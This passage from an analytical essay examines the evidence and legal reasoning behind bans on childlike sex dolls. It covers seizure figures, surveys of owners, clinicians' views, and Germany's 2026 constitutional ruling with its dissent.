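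The French courts used a harm test, but they inferred harm largely from the fact that the criminal law already banned the goods, and did not need evidence of how a doll affects its owner. The test still limited what the state could do, because there was no longer a case for closing the marketplace once the listings were removed. Under an obscenity test, the dolls would still have counted as obscene after their removal.

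### Obscenity, harm and consistency

An obscenity test is practical at a border because an officer can see what a doll looks like but not who will use it or how. Examining use, as the South Korean court demanded, means investigating buyers, which takes time and intrudes on their privacy. Judging by appearance is quicker but less predictable, because the outcome depends on how strongly an officer, judge or jury reacts.

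A strict harm test has the opposite weakness. If British prosecutors had to prove that childlike dolls lead to abuse, they would lose every case, because the present evidence doesn't show this. It doesn't show that the dolls prevent abuse either, so defendants would lose if they had to prove that. The result therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, and assigning that burden is a moral choice about whether it is worse to ban harmless dolls or to allow harmful ones.

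The test in *Conegate* avoids this problem because a court can compare the rules for foreign and domestic goods without studies of doll owners. A court can use it to identify when a government objects to a product only because it comes from abroad, but not to distinguish a sound moral view from shared revulsion. The test also doesn't help importers of childlike dolls in Britain. The adult dolls in *Conegate* escaped the import ban because shops could lawfully sell them, but prosecutors can already use the 1959 Act against anyone who sells a childlike doll.

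### What seizure figures show

Several governments have released figures on the dolls they stop. DW's *British police crack down on realistic child sex dolls* (2017) gives the first British total below, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS takes action to tackle childlike sex dolls* gives the second. Jang took the South Korean series from figures customs sent to a member of parliament, and VICE reported the Australian change.

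| Country | Period | Figure | What officials counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March 2016 to August 2017 | 123 | Seizures of childlike dolls |
| Britain | September 2016 to 2019 | 230 | Seizures of suspected childlike dolls |
| South Korea | 2017 | 13 | Refusals to clear dolls, including adult ones |
| South Korea | 2018 | 101 | Same |
| South Korea | 2019 | 356 | Same |
| South Korea | 2020 | 280 | Same |
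| South Korea | January to August 2021 | 307 | Same |
| Australia | 2020 to 2021 | Up by more than 60% | Seizures of childlike dolls |

The figures show that people in all three countries were trying to import dolls, and roughly how often officials stopped them. They are much weaker evidence of a trend. British police spoke in 2017 of a growing number of imports, but both British totals average roughly six to eight dolls a month. The periods overlap, so adding the totals together could count some dolls twice.

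South Korea's increase is far larger, but it partly reflects official policy. Customs was refusing adult dolls that the Supreme Court had said it should admit, and the court's 2019 ruling may have encouraged more companies to try importing them. After the rules changed, customs began clearing such imports. It had cleared 1,005 dolls since June 2022, including 270 full-body dolls, according to Daum News' *1,005 sex dolls have been imported since last June, customs agency says*.

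The number of seizures also depends on how thoroughly officers search. The British seizures came from a special operation by the National Crime Agency and Border Force, and foreign senders had labelled some of the dolls bound for Britain and Australia as mannequins. Nobody knows how many similar parcels got through, so a rise in seizures could mean more dolls, better searches or less convincing labels.

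Seizure figures are not evidence of whether the dolls are dangerous. Seized dolls never reach their buyers, so the figures don't measure whether owning one would have made a buyer more likely to abuse a child, less likely, or had no effect.

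## Do sex dolls and robots cause harm?

Researchers have to study doll owners to learn whether a doll makes its owner more dangerous. The first survey of people with childlike dolls came out in 2022, three years after Australia banned the dolls and a year after Germany did. That survey and the later ones rely on what anonymous volunteers report about themselves, so they probably understate the danger. Police figures probably overstate it, because they describe people whom officers already had a reason to search.

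### What each hypothesis predicts

The escalation hypothesis predicts that people who get a childlike doll will go on to abuse children more often than similar people who don't, while the substitution hypothesis predicts that they will do so less often. To test either one, researchers would have to follow people from before they bought a doll, or compare two groups that were alike before one of them bought dolls.

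A doll might also have no effect on the risk its owner poses to children. Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, call this the functional model, in which the owner uses the doll for sex, company or a hobby. They add that the effect may vary between owners. A study could then find no average effect even though some owners had become more dangerous and others less.

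Harper and Lievesley use a theory from the psychologist Michael Seto, who separates the motives for abuse, such as a sexual interest in children, from the factors that lead a person to act on them, such as an antisocial personality or drunkenness. A doll could strengthen the motive by rewarding the fantasy or weaken it by relieving frustration. It could also make abuse seem more acceptable to the owner, so even if he feels less frustrated, he is not necessarily less likely to commit abuse.

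The normalisation argument is about how dolls affect people who don't use them. A test would measure public attitudes before and after dolls went on open sale, and compare them with attitudes in a place where dolls weren't openly sold. The empirical studies in Desbuleux and Fuss's review are all about users, so none tests this argument. National crime figures won't help much either, because so few people own dolls. Supporters of substitution sometimes point to the Czech Republic, where reported child abuse fell after the country legalised pornography. But much else changed there in the same years, and pornography is a different product from dolls.

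### Evidence borrowed from abuse images

*Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* (Brown and Shelling, 2019), the review that South Australian legislators quoted, drew on research into abuse images because studies of dolls were lacking. One study of 136 Australian online offenders found that those who watched videos preferred more extreme material than those who looked only at photographs. Brown and Shelling suggest that some offenders might similarly move on to a doll. But the study compared offenders with one another and did not show any of them progressing.

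There is little evidence that image offenders generally progress to abusing children in person. According to official records, typically fewer than 7% later commit such an offence, although offenders' own reports suggest the true share could be much higher. Brown and Shelling also cite a 2014 review that found no direct evidence that viewing images causes abuse. Nobody has established either step in the suggested path from images to dolls and from dolls to abuse.

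Harper and Lievesley object that the review, with no evidence either way, treated desensitisation as a reasonable assumption and played down a possible protective effect. The objection is fair, because the seriousness of a possible harm is a reason for caution but not evidence that the harm occurs.

The Australian Federal Police soon dropped this distinction. In the press release *46-year-old Queensland man sentenced for possessing child-like sex dolls*, they said the institute's research "has found" that doll use may lead to escalation, which the review had called possible but "currently unproven".

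Brown and Shelling found one Australian case in which an offender used an inflatable adult doll to groom a minor, and none involving a childlike doll. One case is too little evidence to estimate how common this is.

### Asking the owners

Harper and Lievesley advertised their survey on forums for doll owners and on two international forums where people attracted to children seek peer support. Their final sample was 85 men who owned a childlike doll and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll. The non-owners are a better comparison group than the general public, because all but five of the owners also said they were attracted to children.

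The main measure was a questionnaire that describes five hypothetical situations involving child abuse and asks respondents to rate their arousal, enjoyment and willingness to act from 1 to 7. Owners scored lower than non-owners overall (2.14 against 3.00) and on willingness to act (1.42 against 2.05). However, only 38 owners and 41 non-owners answered these questions, fewer than half of each group, and the researchers know of no study that links scores on the questionnaire to actual offending.

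More of the men answered questions about what they had done since turning 18.

| Offence admitted | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining or viewing abuse images | 36 of 74 (49%) | 63 of 101 (62%) |
| Sexual contact with someone under 16 | 15 of 74 (20%) | 16 of 102 (16%) |
| Sex with someone who did not consent | 10 of 74 (14%) | 8 of 101 (8%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Harper and Lievesley report similar rates of offending in the two groups, but the samples are too small to show that the rates are similar. For sexual contact with someone under 16, the rate among owners could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower than among non-owners to about 16 points higher. The survey also didn't ask whether an offence came before or after the owner got the doll.

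A further analysis used 20 characteristics at once to distinguish owners from non-owners. Among men who were alike in other respects, owners expected to enjoy abuse more, a result that critics of dolls could quote. But neither side should rely on this analysis, because no more than 79 men could have supplied all the answers it required, and one of its odds ratios is above 8,000, a typical sign of too many variables for too few people.

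Harper and Lievesley found no specific evidence that dolls either protect or endanger children. They favour the functional model. Owners rated emotional uses almost as highly as sexual ones, and many mentioned photography or non-sexual closeness. Only one of the 85 owners gave preventing an offence as a reason for having a doll.

In Desbuleux and Fuss's online survey of 224 people, doll owners attracted to adults and those attracted to children both said they had masturbated less and watched less pornography since getting a doll. Owners attracted to children reported a larger drop in compulsive sexual behaviour, and some said they had become less interested in real children. These reports fit the substitution hypothesis. But the survey had no comparison group, and people are poor judges of how they would have behaved without something they chose to buy and may want to keep.

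A newer study, *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials* (Lievesley and Harper, 2026), covers fictional sexual material about children more broadly, including dolls. The researchers ran two surveys of people attracted to children, with 265 and 733 participants. In the larger survey, people who used such material were more willing to offend, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Among those factors, sexual satisfaction predicted less willingness to offend, and approval of sex between adults and children predicted more.

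This weakens the case for escalation but does not refute it. If fictional material makes people more approving of abuse, holding approval constant hides part of the harm, just as holding perceived risk constant may have hidden part of the effect of disgust in the research on modified food. The case for substitution is also incomplete. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2026) reports in *Sexpuppen mit kindlichem Erscheinungsbild* that Lievesley and Harper suggest the satisfaction people get from such material could make abuse less likely. Their surveys connect satisfaction with lower willingness to offend but did not find lower willingness among people who used the material.

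### Who answers, and who doesn't

The harshest criticism of this research is about the forums its participants come from. *Sexual rights, child rights, and the ethics of prevention* (2025), a commentary in *Child Abuse & Neglect*, describes these forums as places where men share fantasies about children and campaign for the right to buy dolls. It argues that researchers who recruit there turn their participants' political aims into apparently neutral findings.

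The participants had a stake in the results, since anyone who owned a childlike doll in 2022 knew that legislators were banning them and that alarming survey results would help the case for bans. But the non-owners had a similar stake, because 79% of them said they would like a doll, so a shared wish to look harmless doesn't easily explain why owners scored lower. Not everyone tried to look harmless, either, since about half of the owners who answered admitted to abuse images. The commentary is more convincing about the conclusions people draw from such samples than about the researchers' motives.

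Online surveys of current owners miss some of the people for whom dolls turned out worst, such as an owner who went on to abuse a child and is now in prison, or one who threw his doll away because it frightened him and left the forum. They also miss people who found that a doll solved their problem and no longer visit the forums. Nobody knows which group is larger, and a bigger survey on the same forums would have the same gap.

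### What clinicians worry about

Clinicians see fewer people than the surveys cover, but they know them in more depth. Klaus Beier directs the institute for sexual medicine at the Charité hospital in Berlin and speaks for Kein Täter werden, a German network that treats people attracted to children. In 2018 he warned that a doll could weaken a patient's self-control by bringing him closer to what he longs for, and could let him rehearse it. When a film crew asked in 2020 whether dolls lower inhibitions, he said he had not seen this in the few patients concerned. But he said he would always worry that acts with a lifelike object could reinforce distorted ideas about children, a known risk factor.

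The network's coordinator in Ulm had a similar concern, that repeated use could become automatic. All seven patients asked there thought a doll would not help them avoid offending. The sample is tiny, and patients may tell a therapist what they think the therapist wants to hear. But these patients had sought help to avoid harming a child, so their doubts are directly relevant to whether a doll could substitute for abuse.

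Other specialists expect the opposite. Wineke Smid, a Dutch psychologist who works on predicting sexual offences, told a broadcaster that there was no evidence that dolls incite abuse and that a doll would more likely reduce the need for contact with real children, according to NL Times' *Banning child-like sex dolls will not reduce sexual abuse of children* (2022). She called the thought of someone using one "disgusting" but said a state should ban only what is dangerous.

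Beier and Smid both argue from what they know of other offenders and risk factors, and neither had outcome data on dolls. They disagree about which comparison fits. Beier's worry makes more sense if using a doll is mainly practice, while Smid's expectation makes more sense if it is mainly relief.

### Adult dolls and robots

Critics of adult products fear harm to women, while the benefits promised are often medical. *I, Sex Robot* (2018), an editorial by Cox-George and Bewley in a British journal of sexual health, examined the medical claims. Their literature search found no empirical data, according to Harper and Lievesley. The Conversation's *No evidence that sexbots reduce harms to women and children* reports Cox-George and Bewley's conclusion that doctors should not use the robots until someone has tested the supposed benefits. The criminologist who wrote that article, and who also works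 with offenders, feared that the machines could embolden some men who attack women and children.

Since then, researchers have compared men who own adult dolls with men who don't. Desbuleux and Fuss summarized this work in 2024 and found no fundamental difference in psychosexual functioning. The typical owner is a middle-aged, single, heterosexual man with a job and a fairly good income. These surveys also studied volunteers at a single point in time.

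The most worrying result is Desbuleux and Fuss's finding that owners who treated their doll as a partner were moderately more hostile to women than owners who treated it as a sex toy. The partner group was also more inclined to see the doll as human, and more of them said that owning a doll had changed their attitude to women. But they were more likely to agree that the doll had improved their mental health, according to PsyPost's *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals who consider dolls to be their ideal romantic partner* (2022).

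The study found a difference in attitudes toward women between two kinds of doll owner, not between owners and other men. Culture Reframed, a group that campaigns against pornography, overstates this result by presenting the study as showing that doll owners objectify women and are hostile to them. A man who already resents women may be more likely to prefer a doll as a partner. PsyPost reports that the partner group were more often single or divorced, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

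If seeing a doll as human does increase hostility, a talking robot should do more harm than a silent doll, and a robot that always agrees might do even more. Hardly any research could confirm this. So few people own robots that researchers would struggle to find enough of them to survey, and Harper and Lievesley did not ask whether their respondents' dolls were inflatable, silicone or equipped with AI. Companion chatbots have far more users and are easier to study.

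### The 75% figure

Police evidence seems to point strongly in the opposite direction from the surveys. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that police found digital abuse images in 75% of the home searches prompted by the discovery of a childlike doll. Germany's Constitutional Court quotes this figure from *Exploring different national approaches to prohibiting childlike sex dolls* (Loibl, van der Aa and colleagues, 2023), but doesn't give the number of searches. The London Economic reported in 2017 that six of the seven people charged with importing a doll also had abuse images, which is a higher proportion but from a very small group.

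The figure doesn't show that three quarters of all doll owners have abuse images, because of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the group about which someone draws a conclusion. Invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose a country has 10,000 owners of childlike dolls, and police search the homes of 100 of them and find abuse images in 75, but nobody searches the homes of the other 9,900.

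| Invented share of unsearched owners with images | Owners with images, out of 10,000 | Rate among all owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 0.75% |
| 5% | 570 | 5.7% |
| 25% | 2,550 | 25.5% |
| 75% | 7,500 | 75% |
| 100% | 9,975 | 99.75% |

Every row fits the police figure equally well. The searches alone leave the true rate anywhere between less than 1% and nearly 100%.

Neither extreme is plausible, and how accurate the 75% figure is depends on how police choose whom to search. If they mostly search men they have other information about, it is too high for owners in general. If they search everyone whose parcel customs opens, it is a reasonable estimate for people caught importing, but not for those who bought a doll domestically or whose parcel got through. Searches can also miss well-hidden images, which would make the figure too low.

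Other evidence from criminal cases has the same limit. The commentary in *Child Abuse & Neglect* states that most buyers already possess abuse material. Its source, *Sexual offending with child-like sex dolls in Australia* (Richards, Miles and Elias, 2025), analyses 14 court cases, so the statement describes people who ended up in court, not buyers in general. Richards, Elias and Miles (2026) later studied 33 Australian cases from newspaper reports. These offenders also often had other abuse material, and they resembled image offenders more than people who abuse children in person. However, reporters choose which cases to cover, and a case is more newsworthy when the doll is found alongside thousands of images.

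Even the true rate of abuse-image possession among doll owners would not show whether dolls affect it. Suppose police searched all 10,000 owners and found images in 3,000 homes. That would be a far higher rate than in the general population, but men attracted to children are more likely both to buy a childlike doll and to look for abuse images, so the two would be correlated even if the doll had no effect. In Harper and Lievesley's survey, where nearly everyone was attracted to children, more of the men *without* a doll admitted to abuse images. The order of events also matters, since a man who collected images for ten years before he bought a doll did not start because of it.

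### What a seizure tells the police

Searches that uncover abuse images three times out of four are very productive, regardless of what dolls cause. Possessing such images is itself a serious crime, and some of them lead officers to children who need help. The success rate might fall if police searched more widely, but it could fall a long way before the searches stopped being worthwhile.

Seizures also help police identify people they would otherwise miss. By 2017, they had led British investigators to dozens of previously unknown suspects, according to the Irish Examiner's *Suspected paedophiles identified amid surge of child sex doll imports*.

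Lark, Wigley and Berry (2026), in *Border seizures reveal hidden risks of child‑like sex dolls*, describe how border officers intercepted two such dolls that Jason Forbes, a man in Perth, Australia, had ordered in 2024. Police then found that he had made extensive preparations to abduct and abuse a child, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to seven years and five months in prison. Those dolls can't have driven him to plan the abuse, since officers seized them before he could use them, but the seizure led police to discover his plans. Lark and colleagues conclude that a doll is a "potential risk indicator" that can justify an investigation, and is neither a harmless fantasy nor proof that its owner will offend.

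### Why the decisive experiment is so hard

Medical researchers would settle such a dispute with a randomized trial. In 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that childlike robots might treat people attracted to children as methadone treats heroin addicts, and *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (Danaher, 2019) starts from that comparison. But patients in a methadone trial accept most of the risk themselves, while a doll trial would harm children who never agreed to take part if the escalation hypothesis is right.

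Abuse is also difficult to measure. It is rare and hidden enough that a trial would need many participants over several years, and participants who expect a therapist to report them won't admit to abuse. Researchers could instead measure sexual preoccupation or beliefs about children, which change faster, but the usefulness of the result would depend on how closely those measures are linked to abuse.

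Bans also make research harder. Owners who answer a survey may be confessing to a crime, so fewer will take part and those who do will be more guarded. Harper and Lievesley would like to recruit people when they buy a doll, which is hardly possible where buying one is illegal. A clinic would need special permission to supply dolls. Germany's law exempts possession solely for official or professional duties, which might cover a therapist but probably not a patient who takes a doll home.

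After Germany's ban, Desbuleux and Fuss asked doll users, most of them subject to the new law, how it had affected them. Many described stigma and distress, and only a few had given up their doll. A minority said they were now more likely to offend because they had lost an alternative. This claim is serious and may be true, but someone who wanted the ban repealed would also have reason to make it, and the study had no way to check it.

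A strict reading of Cox-George and Bewley's rule would bar dolls and robots from clinical use until their benefits are proven, but nobody can prove a benefit for patients without testing the devices on some of them. Desbuleux and Fuss suggest a supervised trial inside an existing treatment programme, under a special licence and with constant monitoring. They point out that existing programmes are poorly tested. In one follow-up of Kein Täter werden patients, 86% reported further offences after therapy, nearly all of them involving images. They see this as a reason to test alternatives. The commentary in *Child Abuse & Neglect* argues for caution with new programmes because some prevention programmes seem to have increased offending. A small trial with strict rules for stopping early could address both concerns, if any legislature would license it.

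### Studies that need no dolls

Where adult dolls are legal, researchers could study buyers without supplying the dolls themselves. Questioning buyers before delivery and at intervals afterwards would show whether hostility to women comes before the doll or after it. Harper and Lievesley recommend this design, and the main obstacle to using it for adult dolls is funding.

Police already hold much of the information researchers need about childlike dolls. Forces could apply the same search policy to everyone whose doll they seize and publish how many searches found nothing, so that readers could interpret the 75% figure. Researchers could also compare convicted image offenders who had a doll with others who didn't, matched for age and criminal record, and see which group is more likely to later abuse a child. Matching wouldn't remove every difference between the groups, but the study would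 establish doll ownership before measuring later abuse.

A study large enough to test whether dolls increase contact offending would be difficult but possible. If 7% of image offenders without a doll go on to a contact offence, a study would need about 300 offenders with a doll and 300 without to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Australia detected 103 dolls at its border in 2020–21 and 29 in 2022–23, so one country would take many years to collect enough cases, and several would have to pool their records. Lark and colleagues have begun working with the Australian Border Force, which had never given academics this much data on the dolls. They plan to study how the dolls arrive, how officers should classify them and who buys them.

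## How did Germany's constitutional court decide when the evidence was divided?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the ban on childlike sex dolls by six votes to two, in an order dated 21 May 2026 and published in early July. The judges agreed that no study had settled whether the dolls make abuse more or less likely, but disagreed about whether parliament may make owning one punishable by prison while that question remains open.

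### What the law prohibits

Section 184l of the Criminal Code came into force on 1 July 2021. Making, advertising or trading childlike dolls carries up to five years in prison, and buying or possessing one carries up to three, though a judge can impose a fine instead. The law also covers replicas of body parts. It doesn't forbid using a doll, but the court (BVerfG) pointed out that people can rarely use one without possessing it.

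Germany defines a childlike doll more narrowly than Australia does. The doll must resemble a child under 14, rather than under 18, and an objective observer must find it clearly childlike. The judges told courts to consider the whole object, including its size, face, bodily development and, if it is a talking sex robot, its voice. A doll with a child's height but clearly adult features is legal, which had been a worry for some owners. If a court can't tell whether a replica is childlike, its owner has committed no offence.

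Prosecutions seem to be uncommon. German police recorded 52 cases under the section in 2025.

### From abuse cases to a ban

Before 2021, German law did not specifically regulate sex dolls. Between 2017 and 2020, investigators uncovered several exceptionally severe child abuse cases in Staufen, Lügde, Bergisch Gladbach and Münster. From early 2020, the media increasingly reported that childlike dolls were sold openly on platforms such as Amazon and Shein.

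Politicians in several states then demanded a ban. In Berlin's parliament, the CDU group's motion *Sexuellem Missbrauch von Kindern vorbeugen* (2020) cited more than 15,700 reported cases of sexual violence against children in 2019. That figure shows how serious the problem was, but not whether dolls contributed to it. In North Rhine-Westphalia, where three of the four abuse cases had occurred, the state parliament unanimously backed a similar motion.

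In a paper completed on 3 August 2020, the federal parliament's research service reported finding no documented studies of the dolls' effects. More writers found the escalation hypothesis plausible than the substitution hypothesis, and the service noted calls for empirical research to settle the question.

The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats introduced their bill less than three months later. They argued that dolls could awaken or strengthen a wish to abuse a real child, and that punishing buyers as well as sellers would dry up the market. They also wanted to signal that nobody may treat children as sexual objects, even in the form of a replica. In November the justice minister told parliament that nothing was known about the dolls' effects, so she had decided to put protecting children first. Her admission makes precaution a more believable motive here than in Kentucky,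 where an official presented an untested causal claim as fact.

At an expert hearing in December, four of the six experts who addressed the bill's doll clause opposed it, and a fifth was fairly critical. The opponents doubted that parliament had enough evidence of danger to use the criminal law, which German lawyers regard as a last resort. Only Julia Bussweiler, a prosecutor from an internet crime unit, supported the clause. She said police were finding more dolls during abuse investigations, and that abusers in the Bergisch Gladbach case had used dolls to practise what they later did to children. This was the most specific evidence anyone offered, and it suggests that dolls can help someone prepare for abuse, though not that the same people would have left children alone without one.

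The Federal Bar also objected, arguing that the clause punished offensive and "morally contemptible" behaviour instead of protecting anyone. A regional association of Social Democratic lawyers urged its own party to reject the bill. Parliament passed the clause unchanged in March 2021. The governing parties and the right-wing AfD voted for it, while the other three opposition parties abstained.

### The majority's reasoning

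Two men who describe themselves as paedophiles challenged the law in June 2022. Both had owned dolls and said they had given them up only because of the ban. They argued that the state has no right to regulate what a person does alone at home. They also argued that it was inconsistent to allow adult dolls, since one could equally claim that those train men to rape. Parliament could have defended its law before the court but submitted nothing. The justice ministry conceded that there were no clear data but argued that one could at least suspect a causal link.

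The men's most ambitious argument was that using a doll in private belongs to the core of private life, which under German constitutional law the state may not enter, however good its reasons. Sexual behaviour usually belongs to that core. If private doll use did too, the judges would have to strike down the ban on possession without weighing the state's reasons for it.

The majority held that using a doll in secret isn't absolutely protected. Sexual activity loses absolute protection when it encroaches on another person's body or sexual self-determination. The majority reasoned that even secret use affects other people, because parliament could legitimately assume that using a doll increases the danger to children. The owner still has a right to sexual self-determination, but the state can restrict it if the restriction is proportionate.

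The case therefore depended on parliament's assumption about danger and on how strictly the judges would check it. The court has three levels of review. It can reject an assessment only if it is obviously wrong, ask whether it is tenable, or examine its substance closely. The majority chose the second. It acknowledged that the ban intrudes deeply into private life and punishes people long before anyone prepares an actual assault. Normally, uncertainty about the facts must not simply count against the person whose rights are at stake. But the state also has a constitutional duty to protect children, and parliament had little chance of obtaining reliable evidence, so a reasonable judgment from the available information was enough.

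In the majority's view, that information included evidence both for and against a danger. As evidence of danger, it cited the worries of Klaus Beier and a colleague at the prevention network Kein Täter werden, Bussweiler's report that dolls had turned up in abuse investigations, and the British figure that 75% of searches found abuse images. It conceded that finding dolls in the homes of suspected abusers shows at most a correlation, but said parliament could treat this as a sign of a possible causal link. The effect did not have to occur in all or even most users. Parliament also did not have to wait for better studies, because researchers themselves say such studies are hard to carry out.

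The majority also accepted a version of the normalisation argument. The court had held in an earlier case about violent depictions that even pure fiction can violate human dignity if it presents people as objects to use at will. The majority extended this to dolls, which it thought could lower inhibitions even among people who had never owned one. The court's English summary, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints challenging criminal law provisions* (2026), describes the two aims as sufficient to justify the ban "at least in combination".

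The judges decided that the milder options of banning only sales or punishing possession with a regulatory fine would be less effective. They considered the prison terms moderate compared with those for other sexual offences, and noted that the ban leaves owners other forms of sexual expression.

The court distinguished adult dolls from childlike ones because two adults can consent to the act that an adult doll imitates, but a child never can. This is a real moral difference, and most people would probably accept it. But it concerns what the doll represents, not how dangerous it is. If the court had considered only danger, it would have had to compare the risk that childlike dolls pose to children with the risk that adult dolls pose to women.

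### Justice Offenloch's dissent

Two judges voted against the order, and one of them, Justice Offenloch, published his reasons. He called section 184l "legislation of morality" without a sufficient rational basis. He accepted the majority's legal standards, including the tenability test, but reached a different conclusion.

Offenloch began with the core of private life. Its absolute protection matters only when private behaviour affects other people's interests, because otherwise the state would have no reason to interfere. A connection to other people therefore can't remove the protection by itself. The kind and strength of the connection must matter, and he found it too weak here. A person who uses a doll alone has to make a further, generally free decision before assaulting a child. Offenloch compared doll use to evil thoughts, which also tend to precede assaults and make them more likely,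 but harm nobody until someone decides to act on them.

The state can usually act before harm occurs, even when the harm depends on someone's later decision. Governments restrict explosives, for example, though a buyer must still decide to hurt someone. But explosives aren't part of anyone's intimate life, so Offenloch can accept those restrictions and still object to the one on dolls. The argument is much stronger for people who possess a doll, or make one for themselves, than for sellers.

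His second line of attack applies to the whole section. For a risk assessment to be tenable, he wrote, it isn't enough that nobody has refuted it. There must be at least some knowledge that positively supports it, and he found almost none in the majority's list:

- **The studies.** Offenloch could not tell which ones the majority thought supported the danger. As far as he could see, no empirical study even suggested it.
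- **The police evidence.** Attraction to children could explain both the dolls found in abuse investigations and the British 75% figure, so he took neither as a sign that dolls cause abuse.
- **The clinicians.** Their warnings came from television programmes for a general audience. Beier had even said he had not seen the effect in his own few patients, and the colleague seemed to be discussing whether dolls help in therapy.

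Offenloch considered the remaining evidence far too thin to justify a criminal law. The court could have asked Beier for a full expert opinion, but the majority thought that unnecessary. Offenloch said he couldn't tell whether one would have changed the result.

Offenloch has the stronger argument on the evidence. The BVerfG majority described the research as divided, but the division is mostly between surveys that found no sign of escalation and professionals who fear it. The surveys have serious weaknesses and don't show that the dolls are safe, but the lack of firmer evidence does mean that parliament acted on a suspicion. One gap in Offenloch's argument is that he never addressed Bussweiler's claim that abusers had practised on dolls, though the majority didn't rely on that claim either.

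Offenloch also criticised how parliament reached its decision. When the court upheld pandemic restrictions despite scientific uncertainty, it gave weight to parliament's engagement with the science. He saw no serious attempt at such engagement here, only debates overlaid with moral judgment. That is a little harsh, because parliament commissioned a research paper and held a hearing. But the six experts who discussed the clause were lawyers and criminologists, not clinicians, and parliament left the clause unchanged after five of them criticised it.

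He was equally sceptical that the dolls would normalise sex with children. The bill's sponsors had spoken only of sending a signal, so in his view the majority had come up with this danger on its own. Sex with children is an absolute taboo, backed by severe penalties, and he thought it far-fetched that obviously artificial dolls would weaken that taboo. Nobody has tested whether they would, but under his standard the state has to supply the evidence.

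The majority's remaining claim was that the two aims together justify the ban. Offenloch could not understand how they could do so jointly if each fails alone, and he cited a similar complaint in Winfried Hassemer's dissent from the court's 2008 decision on sibling incest. Whether Offenloch is right depends on why each aim fails. Two real but small dangers might together outweigh the owner's interest even if neither would alone, but combining them doesn't help if nobody has shown that either exists. Offenloch objected that the evidence was missing, so the majority needed to show that at least one of the dangers was real.

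He left open whether parliament could ban public display and sales to spare people unwanted encounters with the dolls. Even for that purpose, he thought, judges would have to ask whether an advertising ban, an age limit for buyers and a ban on public display would be enough.

### When precaution could point either way

The justice minister argued that, when in doubt, the law should protect children. This works well when people know which option is dangerous and are unsure only how dangerous it is. For example, a regulator who suspects that a food dye causes cancer can ban it without worrying that the ban will cause cancer. But nobody knows whether banning childlike dolls is the cautious option, because a ban could itself lead to more abuse.

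A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the chance that dolls raise the amount of abuse, and *a* the number of extra cases each year if they do. With the remaining chance, 1 − *p*, dolls lower abuse by *b* cases a year. If preventing abuse by doll users is the only goal, a ban that removes the dolls helps on average only if

*p* · *a* > (1 − *p*) · *b*

Suppose there is a 60% chance that dolls increase abuse and a 40% chance that they reduce it. In the first invented example, they would add 20 cases of abuse a year if harmful and prevent 10 if protective. The expected harm is 0.6 × 20 = 12 cases a year and the expected benefit is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a ban would prevent eight cases a year on average.

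If the two effects were swapped, harmful dolls would add 10 cases and protective dolls would prevent 20. On average, a ban would then prevent 0.6 × 10 = 6 cases a year and cause 0.4 × 20 = 8, a net increase of two, even though dolls are still more likely to be harmful than protective. A legislator who believes that escalation is more likely than substitution therefore hasn't yet shown that a ban protects children, because the size of each effect also matters.

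The majority rightly gave the safety of children outstanding weight, but that weight applies both to children the ban might protect and to children it might endanger. Counting every case of abuse ten times as much would multiply both sides by ten and leave the answer unchanged, so the seriousness of abuse doesn't settle the matter either. The two complainants made essentially this point when they argued that taking dolls away might put children at risk. The majority accepted that dolls might make some users less dangerous, but it weighed the safety of children against the freedom of owners and did not count any children whom the ban might endanger.

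The formula leaves out several things. Dolls may have no effect on abuse, in which case a ban protects nobody but still restricts owners' freedom and takes up police time. Bans also don't remove every doll. If the owners who obey are mainly those for whom a doll replaced abuse, while the dangerous ones keep theirs, a ban could do worse than the formula suggests. But an open market might introduce dolls to many people who would never have looked for one, and some of them might become dangerous.

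The best defence of the majority is that nobody can put reliable numbers on any of this. Someone has to decide without them, and in a democracy that is normally parliament. The judges only had to ask whether a reasonable legislator could believe that the left side is larger, and one could. But another could believe the opposite, and a parliament that had kept the dolls legal for that reason might have passed the same test. The ruling therefore establishes that Germany may ban the dolls, but not that the ban makes children safer. Section 184l sets no date for parliament to check whether it does.

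Supporters of the ban can reply that the normalisation aim doesn't depend on this sum, because *a* and *b* describe only what doll users do. This reply has two versions. If normalisation means that other people become more likely to abuse children, it adds further cases to the left side, but a large enough protective effect could outweigh them, so the sum still matters. If the point is instead that selling a replica of a child for sex violates the dignity of children whatever the effects, the sum is irrelevant. The majority appealed to both versions. No evidence could refute the second, but it also best fits Offenloch's description of moral legislation.

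### Reactions in Germany

German journalists reported that the result was clear but its factual basis was not. ntv's *Verfassungsgericht bestätigt Verbot kinderähnlicher Sexpuppen* (2026) described the court as drawing a clear line, but noted that the judges disagreed. Rhein-Zeitung's *Was für und gegen ein Verbot von Kindersexpuppen spricht* (2026) reported that experts disagreed over whether the law protects children or punishes paedophiles for their fantasies. The court's majority had rejected the claim that it punishes fantasies, because the law applies to outward behaviour such as buying a doll, not to thoughts.

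The legal journalist Christian Rath covered the decision for the newspaper taz. His news report, *Verbot von Kindersexpuppen bleibt* (2026), emphasised the court's concern about lowered inhibitions. His commentary the next day, *Vermutungen über eine Gefahr* (2026), was more critical and described the facts as anything but clear. Rath recalled that the governing coalition had banned the dolls within a year of a 2020 report by the broadcaster RTL, and that there had been no public protest because the law was aimed at paedophiles.

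Some lawyers protested, but they had no voter support. Few politicians would risk their career to defend the owners of childlike dolls, however weak the evidence against the dolls. Disgust could explain the speed of the ban and the lack of opposition, but so could alarm after four horrifying abuse cases. Either way, parliament was under little pressure to examine its assumption, so the court had reason to examine it more closely than the court's majority did.

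## Should disgust ever count as a reason for a law?

Justice Offenloch criticized Germany's ban on childlike dolls as "legislation of morality", but a legal moralist wouldn't consider that an objection. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a state may punish conduct for being immoral, and whether people's disgust is any evidence that the conduct is immoral. They have mostly been thinking of homosexuality and cloning.

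### Devlin, Hart and the jury box

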